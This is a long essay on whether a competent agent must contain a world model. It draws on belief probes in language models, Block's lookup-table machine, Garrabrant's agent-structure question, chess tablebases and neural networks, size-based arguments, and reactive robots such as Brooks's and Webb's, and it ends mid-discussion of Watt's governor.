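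Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked when a language model has something like a belief. They doubted that anyone could infer a language model's beliefs from its bets, as Savage did for people, because it can't collect its winnings and may not want them. But they could open it up, so they looked for an internal mark of truth that the model uses when it decides what to write. They proposed four criteria, each of which comes in degrees:

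- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly true on questions that the model ought to get right.
- Coherence: the readings obey logic or the rules of probability, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation in the way that it would rely on a belief.

They illustrate the criterion of use by asking a model what to take out in the rain. If pushing the model's activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper, that is evidence it relied on the belief. They argue that no criterion is enough alone. Earlier probes trained for accuracy scored over 80%, but fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences with negations, so they had not found a representation of truth.

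Coherence and uniformity were designed for beliefs, but they also distinguish the door agents well. Suppose the hinge rusts and the learner then practises only the one-push bet. Its estimate for one successful push falls to 0.2, while its estimate for two successes in a row stays at 0.49. Taken as claims about the door, these are incoherent, because two successes can't be likelier than one. The planner can't get into this state, because it calculates the second figure from the first and gets 0.04. The learner also fails uniformity. We can read the chance of a successful push directly from the planner's memory whatever the goal is, but we have to take the square root of the learner's estimate for two successes, and use other formulas for other bets.

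*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from the whole computation instead of a single property. Researchers write down a simple causal model of how the task could work, with variables that have clear meanings, and then look for patterns in the network that stand in the same causal relations. Patterns that do so inherit the content of the variables. They are generally not single neurons, and researchers often have to rotate the network's space of activity to find them. In the door example, the simple model would be the planner, and researchers would test whether some pattern in the network does what the planner's 0.7 does for every goal. This approach accounts for dynamics more naturally than the other proposals, because a variable in the planner already has consequences for actions that the planner rejects.

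A match can still be too easy to find, as with Putnam's rock, if researchers have too much freedom in transforming the network's activity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem with how machine learning uses the term. Engineers can compare and manipulate "representations" productively without saying what any of them is about, but a philosophical theory has to explain why a state has one definite content when it correlates with many things. Drawing on Shea, the paper suggests looking at the parts of the network that use the state downstream. In a network trained on the door, that would mean finding out whether the same internal estimate of 0.7 feeds its choices on the one-push, two-push and ten-try bets, or whether each bet has its own estimate.

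## Agents that look up every answer in a table

Each bet has its own row in the table, and nothing links the rows. Anyone who thinks that a competent agent must contain a world model has to say where the model is in an agent that only finds the right row and does what is written there. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a machine of this kind could think.

### A conversation from a list

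*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. On this definition, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever someone types is intelligent.

Block asked readers to imagine every conversation short enough to type in an hour, a huge but finite number. A large team records the conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with all three sentences, and so on. In another version, the team stores a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

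Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would match a person for the whole hour. So the ability to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is good at chess.

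Nobody could build Block's machine, because by his estimate it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied to this objection that a definition of intelligence has to be right about imaginary cases too. The same reply applies to world models, since the recovery theorem covers every competent agent, however large.

### The same machine at the door

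The door's table is Block's tree with pushes and pulls as the replies. It has a row for each combination of goal and history that the agent could meet. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, noticed that a table like Block's can leave out its own side of the conversation, because the judge's messages determine its earlier replies. The door's table can likewise leave out the agent's actions and list only what the door did.

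These are some of the rows for the ten-try bets, in which the agent first pulls to bet on at most r successes or pushes to bet on more than r.

| r | The door so far | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Open | Push |
| 7 | Open | Pull |
| 7 | Open, shut | Push |
| 7 | Open, shut, shut | Push |
| 7 | Open, shut, open | Pull |

There are eleven such bets, with r from 0 to 10, and each needs about 1,535 rows, for a total of nearly 17,000. In all but eleven of these rows, the agent pushes the door if it is shut and pulls it if it is open. An engineer could merge the rows that follow this pattern into two, leaving a table of thirteen rows.

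The recovery procedure needs only the eleven opening rows, seven with the action "push" and four with "pull". It returns 0.65, as it does for the planner. Each of these rows gives only an action, and none records how often the door opens.

### Is the model spread over the rows?

One answer is that the rows together contain the model, though no single row does. The model is easy to read from them by counting the opening rows whose entry is "push", subtracting a half and dividing by ten. The same calculation works on any flawless table of ten-try bets, whatever the door.

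McDermott's defence of Block's machine supports this answer. He thinks people call the machine stupid because they look at the simple program that searches the table, when they should consider the whole table. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, and a tool automatically rewrote it as a table that gave the same replies. The tool would add no thinking, and McDermott argues we should grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original program, because the table is only an "optimized" version of it with a shorter lifespan.

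We can convert the planner in the same way. Suppose it writes each answer in a notebook and checks the notebook before calculating anything. Once it has met every bet, it never calculates again. We could then remove its arithmetic and its four rows of probabilities, leaving only the table of answers, without changing any of its choices. If the planner had a model, we can ask when it lost it.

The planner stops using its model one bet at a time, as it fills the notebook. Before it has met the bet with r = 6, overwriting its 0.7 with 0.2 would make it pull instead of push. After it has written "push" in the notebook for that bet, overwriting the 0.7 doesn't change its choice. So conversion to a table can preserve every choice while ending the choices' dependence on the model. McDermott might be right about mental states, if they survive the conversion, but the planner's use of its model does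 not.

A misprint is a harder problem for the idea that the rows jointly contain a model. Suppose the opening row for r = 3 reads "pull" by mistake. Counting the pushes now gives 0.55, and raising r one step at a time until the agent first pulls gives 0.25. Starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range skips the bad row and still gives 0.65. All three methods agree on a correct table, so there it doesn't matter which one we call reading the model. With the misprint, the table no longer gives a single estimate of how often the door opens.

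Like this misprint, most ways of filling in the eleven opening rows are wrong for every possible door. There are 2,048 ways to fill them in, and only eleven are right for some door. Any number from 0 to 1 in place of the planner's 0.7 would still describe a possible door, though it might be the wrong one. The table's rows are consistent only because the engineer got each one right, and nothing in the agent keeps them consistent.

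### Does the model belong to whoever wrote the table?

Block thought that all the intelligence the machine shows is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun and put it in. In a 1997 mailing-list post, *PHIL/AI*, Hal Finney imagined making such a table by running every possible conversation through a conscious program and recording its replies. He concluded, in a passage that Leitl (1997) quotes, that the table is a "conduit" to the program or person behind it. On this view, the door's 0.7 is in the engineer who measured the door and did the sums.

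That explains well where the answers came from, but the agent doesn't use the engineer's knowledge when it acts. Block contrasted his machine with a two-way radio, where the person at the other end hears the question before answering, whereas the machine's programmers never see what the judge types. If the door's hinge rusts and the engineer finds out, the agent will keep giving the old answers until someone rewrites the table.

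A table can also be produced by something that doesn't know the dynamics. Block remarked in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, and lucky coin tosses could produce the door's table. A simple machine could produce the table without relying on luck by playing both sides of each bet a few hundred times and writing down whichever side won more often. The machine would never count successful pushes, and nobody would have estimated the 0.7.

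### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked a general question that covers these cases: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture? He meant, roughly, an architecture with a world model and a goal, which searches through its possible outputs for one that should achieve the goal according to the model.

Garrabrant didn't accept a giant table as a counterexample, because the only way to get one that behaves like an agent might be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. Printing every possible table doesn't get around this. A program could print all 2,048 versions of the eleven opening rows without any knowledge of the door, but picking out the right one would still require that knowledge. He therefore conjectures that when a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history,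 or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last clause covers a table produced by lucky coin tosses, since nobody would single it out without checking it against the door.

Garrabrant said the question was not well specified, and he mostly expected the answer to be no. The conjecture is trivially true if we define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, and nearly trivial if almost anything can count as a model. In the discussion of his question, someone mentioned the Sphex wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Evolution may have done the searching, with the environments of the wasp's ancestors serving as the model. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution.

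With a definition that wide, the machine that played every bet also used a model, the door itself. The conjecture then amounts to little more than the claim that the right answers have to come from somewhere. If a model has to predict results without producing them, the machine is a problem for the conjecture. Garrabrant could still point to the machine's builder, presumably an agent with a model of many things, but the builder need not have known anything about this door.

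The conjecture might be true in some useful form, but the world model could still be in a factory or in the distant past. The conjecture therefore wouldn't show whether the agent itself would cope with a rusty hinge.

### Does the model exist before anyone computes it?

The remaining answer is that no model exists until someone runs the recovery procedure. The observer supplies the list of goals, knows what "more than six out of ten" means, and does the division. If the engineer had labelled the goals with arbitrary codes, an outsider with only the table would not know which rows to compare.

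This can't be right about the number itself. When the observer runs the same procedure on a flawless table for a door that opens on 80% of pushes, it returns 0.75. Because the procedure was the same both times, the difference in results must have come from the tables, which already differed before the observer tested them.

It is more convincing as a claim about what someone can do with the number. The table stops at ten tries, but an observer who has recovered 0.65 can choose a side for every twenty-try bet and will choose the better one in 20 of the 21. The agent could gain the same ability if someone added a part that ran the recovery procedure on the agent's own rows and used the result for longer bets. The agent would then use a model for those bets, while its choices on the ten-try bets would not change.

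### Chess endings

Chess programs use real tables that are enormous. An endgame tablebase lists the result, with best play by both sides, of every position with a given set of pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by Lichess contributor revoof, reports that the full set for seven pieces, counting the kings, covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about a third of a bit per position. *Op1*, from the same free chess site, describes a newer set for eight pieces, limited to positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. This set takes up 63 tebibytes and covers about 500 trillion positions, or 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions.

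Programs compute these tables from the rules of chess by working backwards. A program starts from the checkmates and marks every position from which a single move gives checkmate, then every position in which all the defender's moves lead to a marked position, and so on. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which earlier tables already cover. Positions that the program never marks as wins or losses are draws. The causal history that Garrabrant describes is easy to trace here, because a program with an exact model of chess applied it to hundreds of trillions of positions before anyone used the result in a game.

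According to the python-chess library's manual, *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, a query returns a number rather than a move. The number shows who is winning, or how far off the next capture, pawn move or checkmate is. To choose a move, a program has to list the legal moves, look up the position that each one leads to, and take the best. Lichess's server also looks up every position that is one move away. The program therefore uses one step of the dynamics and relies on the table for the rest of the game. This is enough to play very long wins. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a 584-move win in the eight-piece set, although under the usual rules a player could claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

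Some tables can't be read correctly without the rules of the game, even to look up a single position. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues explain in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the Syzygy tables often store something other than the true result for positions where a capture is possible, to make the files smaller. The program that reads the tables tries the captures and corrects the answer.

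A chess program with a tablebase is a planner that looks one move ahead, and it uses its knowledge of the rules as a world model. If the rules changed so that knights could no longer move backwards, and someone updated the part of the program that lists legal moves, the program would immediately stop moving knights backwards. But it would still choose among the remaining moves using table results that assume both players' knights can retreat. Correcting those results would require recomputing the whole table.

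## What small size and wide generalization imply about internal structure

A chess program can look up any position with seven pieces, but positions in the middle of a game have twenty or thirty, and no table will ever cover those. A program that plays them well must be doing something else. The same reasoning seems to apply to any capable agent. It starts from more than the recovery procedure does, because it uses the agent's size as well as its choices. In full, the argument runs:

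1. The agent answers more questions correctly than it has room to store answers for.
2. So it computes at least some of its answers.
3. The most compact way to compute them goes through the dynamics of the environment.
4. So the agent contains a model of the dynamics.

### The smallest possible table

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes the first two steps exact. Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input and every output and answers by searching for a match. An engineer can abbreviate the stored items, giving the shortest codes to those that occur most often. But the program has to be able to tell the codes apart, which limits how short they can get. If the table has T entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and the i-th distinct item occurs nᵢ times, the smallest possible table takes

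Σ nᵢ log₂(T / nᵢ) bits.

If no item occurs twice, this comes to T log₂ T. A thousand inputs with a thousand different outputs make T = 2,000, so the table needs at least 21,900 bits. A 5,000-bit program that gets all thousand right is therefore not a lookup table, though it might still be computing some other function that agrees with the intended one on the inputs we tried.

Harwood cares about the difference between a finite table and a program that computes the same answers because the two must differ on some input outside the table. Harwood accepts that there is little interesting difference between them if the table covers every input the program could receive.

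The bound is less useful for agents because it counts the bits needed to store the inputs, and an ordinary array doesn't store them. Suppose an agent has to choose among 5 actions in each of 20 states, and uses all the actions equally often. The formula gives 173 bits. But if the states are numbered, the program can store the actions in state order, which takes only 46 bits. That program is also a lookup table under any sensible definition, so a safer bound counts only the outputs.

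Programs can also mix the two methods. One of Harwood's examples finds the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square in a ten-row table. Harwood counts this as computing the function because it works for every whole number. A commenter replied that almost all real programs are mixtures like this. Harwood agreed that ruling out a table anywhere in a program would depend on the number of distinct outputs, and an agent with five actions has only five. The second step therefore proves that a small, capable agent does some computing, which might consist of sorting situations into groups and looking up an action for each.

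### Counting bits in a small environment

The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment had 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. Suppose that, in an environment of this size, each goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The best policy for one reward function names an action for each state, so specifying it takes 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits.

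The dynamics cover 100 combinations of state and action, each with five outcome probabilities. These add up to 1, so four numbers are enough for each combination. That makes 400 numbers, which take 3,200 bits at 8 bits each. Separate tables take slightly less than that for 68 reward functions and slightly more for 69.

This count understates the planner's size, because a planner must also store which five states can follow each action. That takes about 1,400 more bits and moves the crossing point to 99 reward functions. If the planning code takes 1,000 bytes, the crossing point moves to about 270. But only the tables grow with each new reward function, so the planner is still smaller once there are enough of them.

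That conclusion depends on how the agent learns its goal. If the agent receives the whole reward function each time, the planner needs no extra storage. If it receives only a label, such as "goal 12", the planner also has to store what each label means. A list of 20 rewards at 8 bits each takes 160 bits, more than three times as much as the policy for that goal, so the planner would never become smaller than the stored policies, however many goals there were.

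Many useful sets of goals are also too small for the argument to apply. An agent that takes the best route to whichever of the 20 states someone names needs only 20 tables, or 929 bits, which is less than a third of the size of the dynamics.

### What one policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) that all 46 of those bits are information about the environment. Their observer first treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is best for some reward function. If there are n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed time, discounts later ones or averages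 them.

To prove this, suppose two policies for the door differ only in that one pushes a shut door and the other pulls it. If the first policy is best in some environment, then exchanging the effects of pushing and pulling a shut door gives an environment where the second is best, because the second has the same effects there as the first had originally. This exchange pairs up the environments and preserves volume, so each policy is best in an equal share of the space. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which one is best narrows the possible environments to one part in 5²⁰, which is about 46 bits of information. Ties don't affect the count, because the environments in which two policies do equally well have zero total volume, just as a line has no area.

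The door has two states and two actions, so the best policy for one reward function carries two bits. An agent that earns a reward whenever the door is open will push in both states. We can infer from one bit that pushing is more likely than pulling to open a shut door, and from the other that pushing is more likely to leave an open door open. We can't infer from either whether the door sticks on 30% or 99% of pushes.

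For one reward function, storing a model takes more space than storing the policy. All 5²⁰ policies are equally likely beforehand, so no method of storing them can use fewer than 46 bits on average, and the dynamics would take about seventy times as much space. A model is worth its size only when the agent has a variety of goals. The theorem covers only perfect agents that see the whole state, keep no memory and never randomize. Harwood and colleagues also say that it does not address the "form or implementation" of an internal model.

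### How many goals there are, and how many anyone tries

The either-or goals in the recovery theorem are far more varied than reward functions listed one by one. According to Cifuentes, with |S| states and |A| actions, the number of these goals grows with depth n roughly as 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|). The door has more than 10⁷⁷ goals of depth 2. Even if each goal offers only two options, the number grows as 2^(2n|S||A|), so the door still has at least 65,000 goals at depth 2 and 16 million at depth 3. No agent could store a separate answer for each of the unrestricted goals, so any agent that is competent at all of them satisfies the first step.

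Nobody can test an agent on every possible goal, though. The number of two-option goals used in Cifuentes's proof grows only in proportion to depth. For bets of up to a hundred tries, there are about a hundred such goals per transition, or 800 for the door. An agent could store its opening action for each of them in 100 bytes and play out the bets with a short routine. It would pass the whole recovery procedure but might fail at any other goal. Picking test goals at random from the full set avoids this problem, because an agent with a few stored answers would almost never have one for the goal it was given.

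### Short programs that skip the dynamics

The third step fails for some very simple agents. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of an agent that solves any maze without loops by always following the left-hand wall. The rule takes a few lines of code and works in infinitely many mazes, so the agent can't be storing an answer for each one, but it also has no map and makes no predictions.

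The left-hand rule works because every maze poses the same kind of problem. If the agent could also be asked to take the shortest route, or to visit a certain corner first, it would need more than the rule. A wider range of goals makes shortcuts harder to find, but it doesn't always eliminate them. Suppose the agent at the door has to bet on whether more than r of the next N pushes will succeed. A planner adds up the chances of every possible number of successes above r. A much shorter method is to bet on "more than r" whenever r is at most 0.7N − 0.5, which gives the right answer for every bet of up to ten pushes.

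The shortcut supports the third step in part. It contains the 0.7, and if the hinge rusted and someone changed that number to 0.2, almost all of the agent's bets would be right again. By the definition used here, the agent therefore uses a model of what a push does to a shut door. But the shortcut contains only the number these bets depend on, so it wouldn't help with a goal that involves pulling. To bet on several successes in a row, the agent would need a second shortcut, which might share the 0.7 or contain its own copy in another form. The more kinds of bet the agent makes, the more space it saves by sharing one number. This is only a tendency, and it would take a proof to show that the shortest program always works through the dynamics. Such proofs are difficult because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given behaviour.

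### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess is a practical test of the argument because its dynamics are known exactly and fit into a few thousand bytes. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network with 270 million parameters trained to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches ahead. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, and the network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. During play, ordinary chess code lists the legal moves, the network scores each one, and the program chooses the highest score without searching ahead. Its rating was 2895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs.

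The network is large enough to store the best move for every training position, so its size alone doesn't show that it computes its moves. A position has about 30 legal moves, so naming the best one takes about 5 bits, and doing so for every training position takes under 3 billion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network holds 8.6 billion bits. However, it also plays well in positions that weren't in its training data, which is evidence against pure storage. It solved 95% of the test puzzles, only 1.3% of which began from a position in the training data.

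Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based estimates. This is different from searching, as the network's play in won positions showed. Several moves there would get the top score, and because the network judged each position afresh, it sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any. A planner that had found a checkmate in three moves would have played it. The researchers had to add a safeguard that used Stockfish.

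In that program, ordinary code supplied the legal moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to choose a move directly, with no filter for illegal moves. They removed from its training data every position that requires a promoted pawn, such as one with three white queens. About 97% of its moves were legal on positions of the kind they had removed, and 90% were legal on contrived boards with up to fifteen white knights. So the network had learned how the pieces move, a substantial part of the game's dynamics, in a form that carries over to boards unlike any in its training.

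The network generalized less well when choosing among legal moves. It picked Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary positions, 30% of those with extra pieces and 2% of the contrived ones. These figures exaggerate the decline, because a player with fifteen knights usually has many good moves and no reason to prefer Stockfish's. In puzzles with only one good move, the network's first move matched Stockfish's 68% of the time on unfamiliar boards and 71% on ordinary ones. The results are consistent with a mixture of general rules about the pieces and judgements that depend on familiar positions.

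Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, suppressed small parts of the activity in a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and observed how its move preferences changed. They found separate, largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves, carrying information such as which squares a bishop controls and which squares an enemy rook defends. In one position where White could give checkmate immediately, the network gave the mating move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Lin and colleagues traced this preference to the network giving too much weight to defence. Any program that tried each legal move and checked the result would have found the mate. The network therefore uses many facts about how pieces act on the board, but doesn't reliably work out where a single move leads. Monroe, Eilender and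 colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer* that other researchers have found evidence of learned planning in one of Leela's networks, so these networks may also do some looking ahead.

### Time as well as size

A program that contained only the rules of chess and searched every possible continuation would be very short and play perfectly, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. An agent that has to answer quickly needs stored results or shortcuts, which take up space. This is why the chess networks are so much larger than the rules of the game.

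In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rises from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card. The program stores the same information in both cases, so the improvement comes from extra computing time. An argument from size therefore has to state how long the agent may take, because a limit on program length favours slow planners, while a limit on time favours large networks full of shortcuts.

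Training also doesn't find the most efficient program. The 270-million-parameter network was not the most compact way to play chess at its level. Monroe and colleagues built a 191-million-parameter network with a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the larger network on the same scale. The smaller network treats each square of the board as a separate input, adjusts its attention to the way chess pieces move, and makes one pass per move. The larger network needed about 56 times as much computation because it scores each legal move separately.

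An agent can also answer many test questions well and still play poorly. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that when a chess network was trained further on a fixed set of positions from outside its own games, its tactics in single positions improved but its strength over whole games collapsed. Puzzles require different skills from the positions an agent reaches in its own play, so it can generalize widely over puzzles without doing so over those positions.

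### Tables whose entries are small programs

Large language models, which learn to predict text, can answer far more questions than they could store answers to. *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they do this without the structure of an agent. On this account, a language model is a huge collection of circuits, each a short calculation suited to some kind of situation, and the circuits can work on one another's outputs. Such a model computes its answers and can combine circuits in new ways, so it passes the first two steps, but it need not contain any general model of the world.

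The post's evidence is mostly the author's impression that language models seem to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new plan. Commenters objected that a long chain of shallow circuits can carry out any program. Models that write out their reasoning run many such steps, and each step can draw on internal activity from earlier ones as well as on the written words. The author concedes that long chains of reasoning might make the whole picture irrelevant. The planner at the door also runs on shallow circuits, since its chip only performs simple operations one after another, so we have to look at how a system's circuits work together to find out whether it plans.

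*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) derives a prediction from a similar idea. If language models succeed only at tasks similar to those in their training data, then a task's rarity should predict their failures better than it predicts people's. The post's example is "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. A planner given the new rules can use them immediately, whereas shortcuts learned from ordinary chess would often mislead. Changing the rules tests structure better than asking more questions under the old ones, because it can distinguish agents that the old questions could not.

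### What a proof would need

LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page collects posts on Garrabrant's question about behaviour and architecture. Altair tried to state the question precisely enough to be proved or refuted. Altair defines agent structure as a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of actions, and a representation of the agent's values used to choose among those outcomes.

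Altair's sketch starts with a class of environments and a class of policies defined partly by their internal workings. Each policy runs in every environment for some number of steps and gets one overall score. The sketch then removes policies that score too far below the ideal and those whose programs exceed a certain length. The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. The limit must be high enough to allow at least one real agent, or no good policies would remain.

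Each policy also has a degree of agent structure, perhaps 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least structure a policy could have, given its length, running time and shortfall in performance. Ideally, this minimum would approach 1 as the policies ran for longer and the filters became stricter. Altair doesn't call this a conjecture, because the sketch gives the type of each mathematical object but leaves most of them undefined. The claim might also be false, since some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit with no agent structure at all. Altair would find a proof of that just as exciting.

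Besides the length limit, Altair also suggests excluding tables by requiring policies to be robust, since any finite table may lack the rows it needs in some wider class of environments. This would exclude tables directly for failing to generalize, however much space was available.

Requiring neither small size nor wide generalization would rule out an agent that follows the left-hand wall, which is shorter than any planner and never fails in a maze without loops. A proof that these properties imply a particular internal structure would therefore need a class of environments and goals that no such shortcut can handle. It would also need a definition of structure under which two programs with the same behaviour can differ. Under one candidate, the test of revision, a program has the structure if a single change inside it corrects every choice that depends on a given transition. The proof would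 also have to show that every short program without this structure performs badly, which is much harder than showing that some planner is short.

Altair's limit applies to a program's length, not to the time it takes to compute each action. A theorem of this form might hold for short, slow programs but have little bearing on neural networks, which must compute each action in a fixed number of steps. Networks are also far above the minimum length. A limit high enough to allow a chess network with 270 million parameters would leave room for many thousands of copies of the rules of chess, and would also allow a great many programs that play well without using those rules.

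## Reactive robots and mechanical governors

The agent that follows the left-hand wall is hypothetical, but engineers have built many working machines on the same principle, some of them to show that a robot doesn't need a model of its surroundings. We can inspect every part of these machines, so they are a good test of whether competence at a task implies a model.

### Robots that look again

Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, relied on a stored description of the world. It took pictures of a room, added what it found to a set of logical statements, and ran a planning program on them to produce a series of actions. The method worked because the engineers had lit the walls evenly, fitted dark baseboards to mark the edge of the floor, and painted the faces of the few large blocks in different colours.

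Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that any vision system could produce such a description of an ordinary office, and thought a robot could manage without one. In 1991 he summed up this view in the slogan "The world is its own best model." A robot that can check its sensors at any moment has little use for a stored copy of its surroundings, which takes time to build and soon goes out of date.

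Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. About once a second, one part of its program turned the echoes into a list of distances and directions. A second part stopped the wheels if the list showed anything directly ahead. A third part treated every echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and added up the pushes. If the total was strong enough, the robot turned in that direction and drove forward. Brooks then added a layer that chose a random heading about every ten seconds and included it in the sum as a pull, so the robot wandered while still veering away from things. Another layer chose distant places to head for. The layers all ran at once, with no central description of the room.

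Allen's list of echoes is a state representation that lasts about a second. The obstacle-avoiding layer doesn't predict what would happen if the robot bumped into something, and an observer couldn't recover such a prediction from the robot's behaviour. Allen steers around a cardboard box exactly as it steers around a concrete pillar. Its path is equally consistent with the belief that boxes can't move and the belief that they are fragile.

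Brooks also drew on an American military project to develop a vehicle that could drive itself along a paved road. The first attempts built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but the models were often wildly wrong. Two teams then switched to finding the patch of road in the camera image and steering to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. This is good evidence about what worked with the cameras and computers of the 1980s, but it doesn't show that a vehicle with an accurate model would have driven worse.

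### Crossed wires

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts that are simpler than Allen. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor turn faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the cart turns left and speeds toward the lamp. If each wire runs to the motor on the same side instead, the cart turns away from the lamp. People watching the carts tend to call the first cart aggressive and the second timid.

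Whether the wires must be crossed for the cart to seek lamps depends partly on how it steers. Suppose a builder adds belts so that each motor drives the wheel on the other side. The cart with crossed wires would now avoid lamps, and the builder would have to uncross the wires to make it seek them again. An engineer who found only the crossed wires couldn't tell whether they belonged to a lamp-seeker without belts or a lamp-avoider with belts. The wiring combines the goal with the dynamics, as the learner's estimates do at the door.

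Someone who watches the cart reach lamp after lamp, and assumes that it is built to do so, can infer that its wiring suits its steering. This inference gives one bit of information about the dynamics, but it doesn't reveal how sharply the cart turns for a given difference in wheel speed, since a cart that turned half as sharply would also reach most lamps.

### A cricket's ears

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song and ignoring other sounds. Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a robot that does this without a separate recogniser, although an obvious design would use one part to recognise the song and another to locate it.

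A cricket's eardrums are on its legs, and air tubes connect them. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, through the tubes, from inside. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the sound's direction. The robot has two microphones 18 millimetres apart and a circuit that combines each signal with a delayed copy of the other. The delay is a quarter of a cycle at 4.7 kHz, the song's pitch. The robot locates sounds at other pitches less accurately, so its ears already favour songs at the right pitch.

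Four simulated neurons control the robot's turns. Each ear feeds an input neuron, which fires sooner when the sound is louder. The input neuron excites a motor neuron on its own side and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side, so whichever side fires first controls the turn. A rapid series of signals also weakens the connections, which need a gap to recover, so only the start of each burst of sound has much effect. The motor neuron fires only after several such starts in quick succession. A continuous sound therefore produces no turns, and neither does a slow series of bursts, because the effect of each burst fades before the next arrives.

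Webb and Harrison played sound bursts of the right pitch to the robot at intervals from 18 to 82 milliseconds. It followed only those between 26 and 58 milliseconds, a preference closely resembling the cricket's. It also reproduced behaviour that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser. With a song playing from directly overhead, the robot meandered as crickets do. When a continuous tone also played on one side, it headed the opposite way, where the song's pattern was clearer. So four neurons are enough for this behaviour, although a real cricket has about 100,000 times as many and might do it differently.

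An observer who assumes the robot is good at finding crickets could infer from these choices that males sing in bursts 26 to 58 milliseconds apart. This is a fact about the environment, but not about what any action does.

Webb and Harrison had to consider predicting the effects of actions when they added a second reflex to their robot. When an insect drifts off course, the whole scene appears to rotate, and the insect turns to correct the drift. On the robot, this reflex also opposed every deliberate turn towards the song, because those turns make the scene rotate too. An old proposal in biology is that the animal predicts the rotation its own turn will cause and cancels it out. A robot that did this would contain a small model of its own dynamics. But the rotation signal also depends on the pattern of the surroundings, so an exact prediction is impossible, and even a rough one needs careful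 timing. Webb and Harrison instead had each turn towards the sound switch off the visual reflex. The robot reached the loudspeaker in 20 of 22 trials with the song-following circuit alone, and in every trial with the reflex and the switch added.

### Arms and a valve

James Watt adapted a device from windmills to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed as its load varied. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage partly closes the steam valve as the arms rise, which slows the engine, and opens it as they fall.

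In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed this governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and how far to move the valve, move the valve, and start again. Watt's device does the same job without going through these steps. Van Gelder argued that it is a mistake even to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

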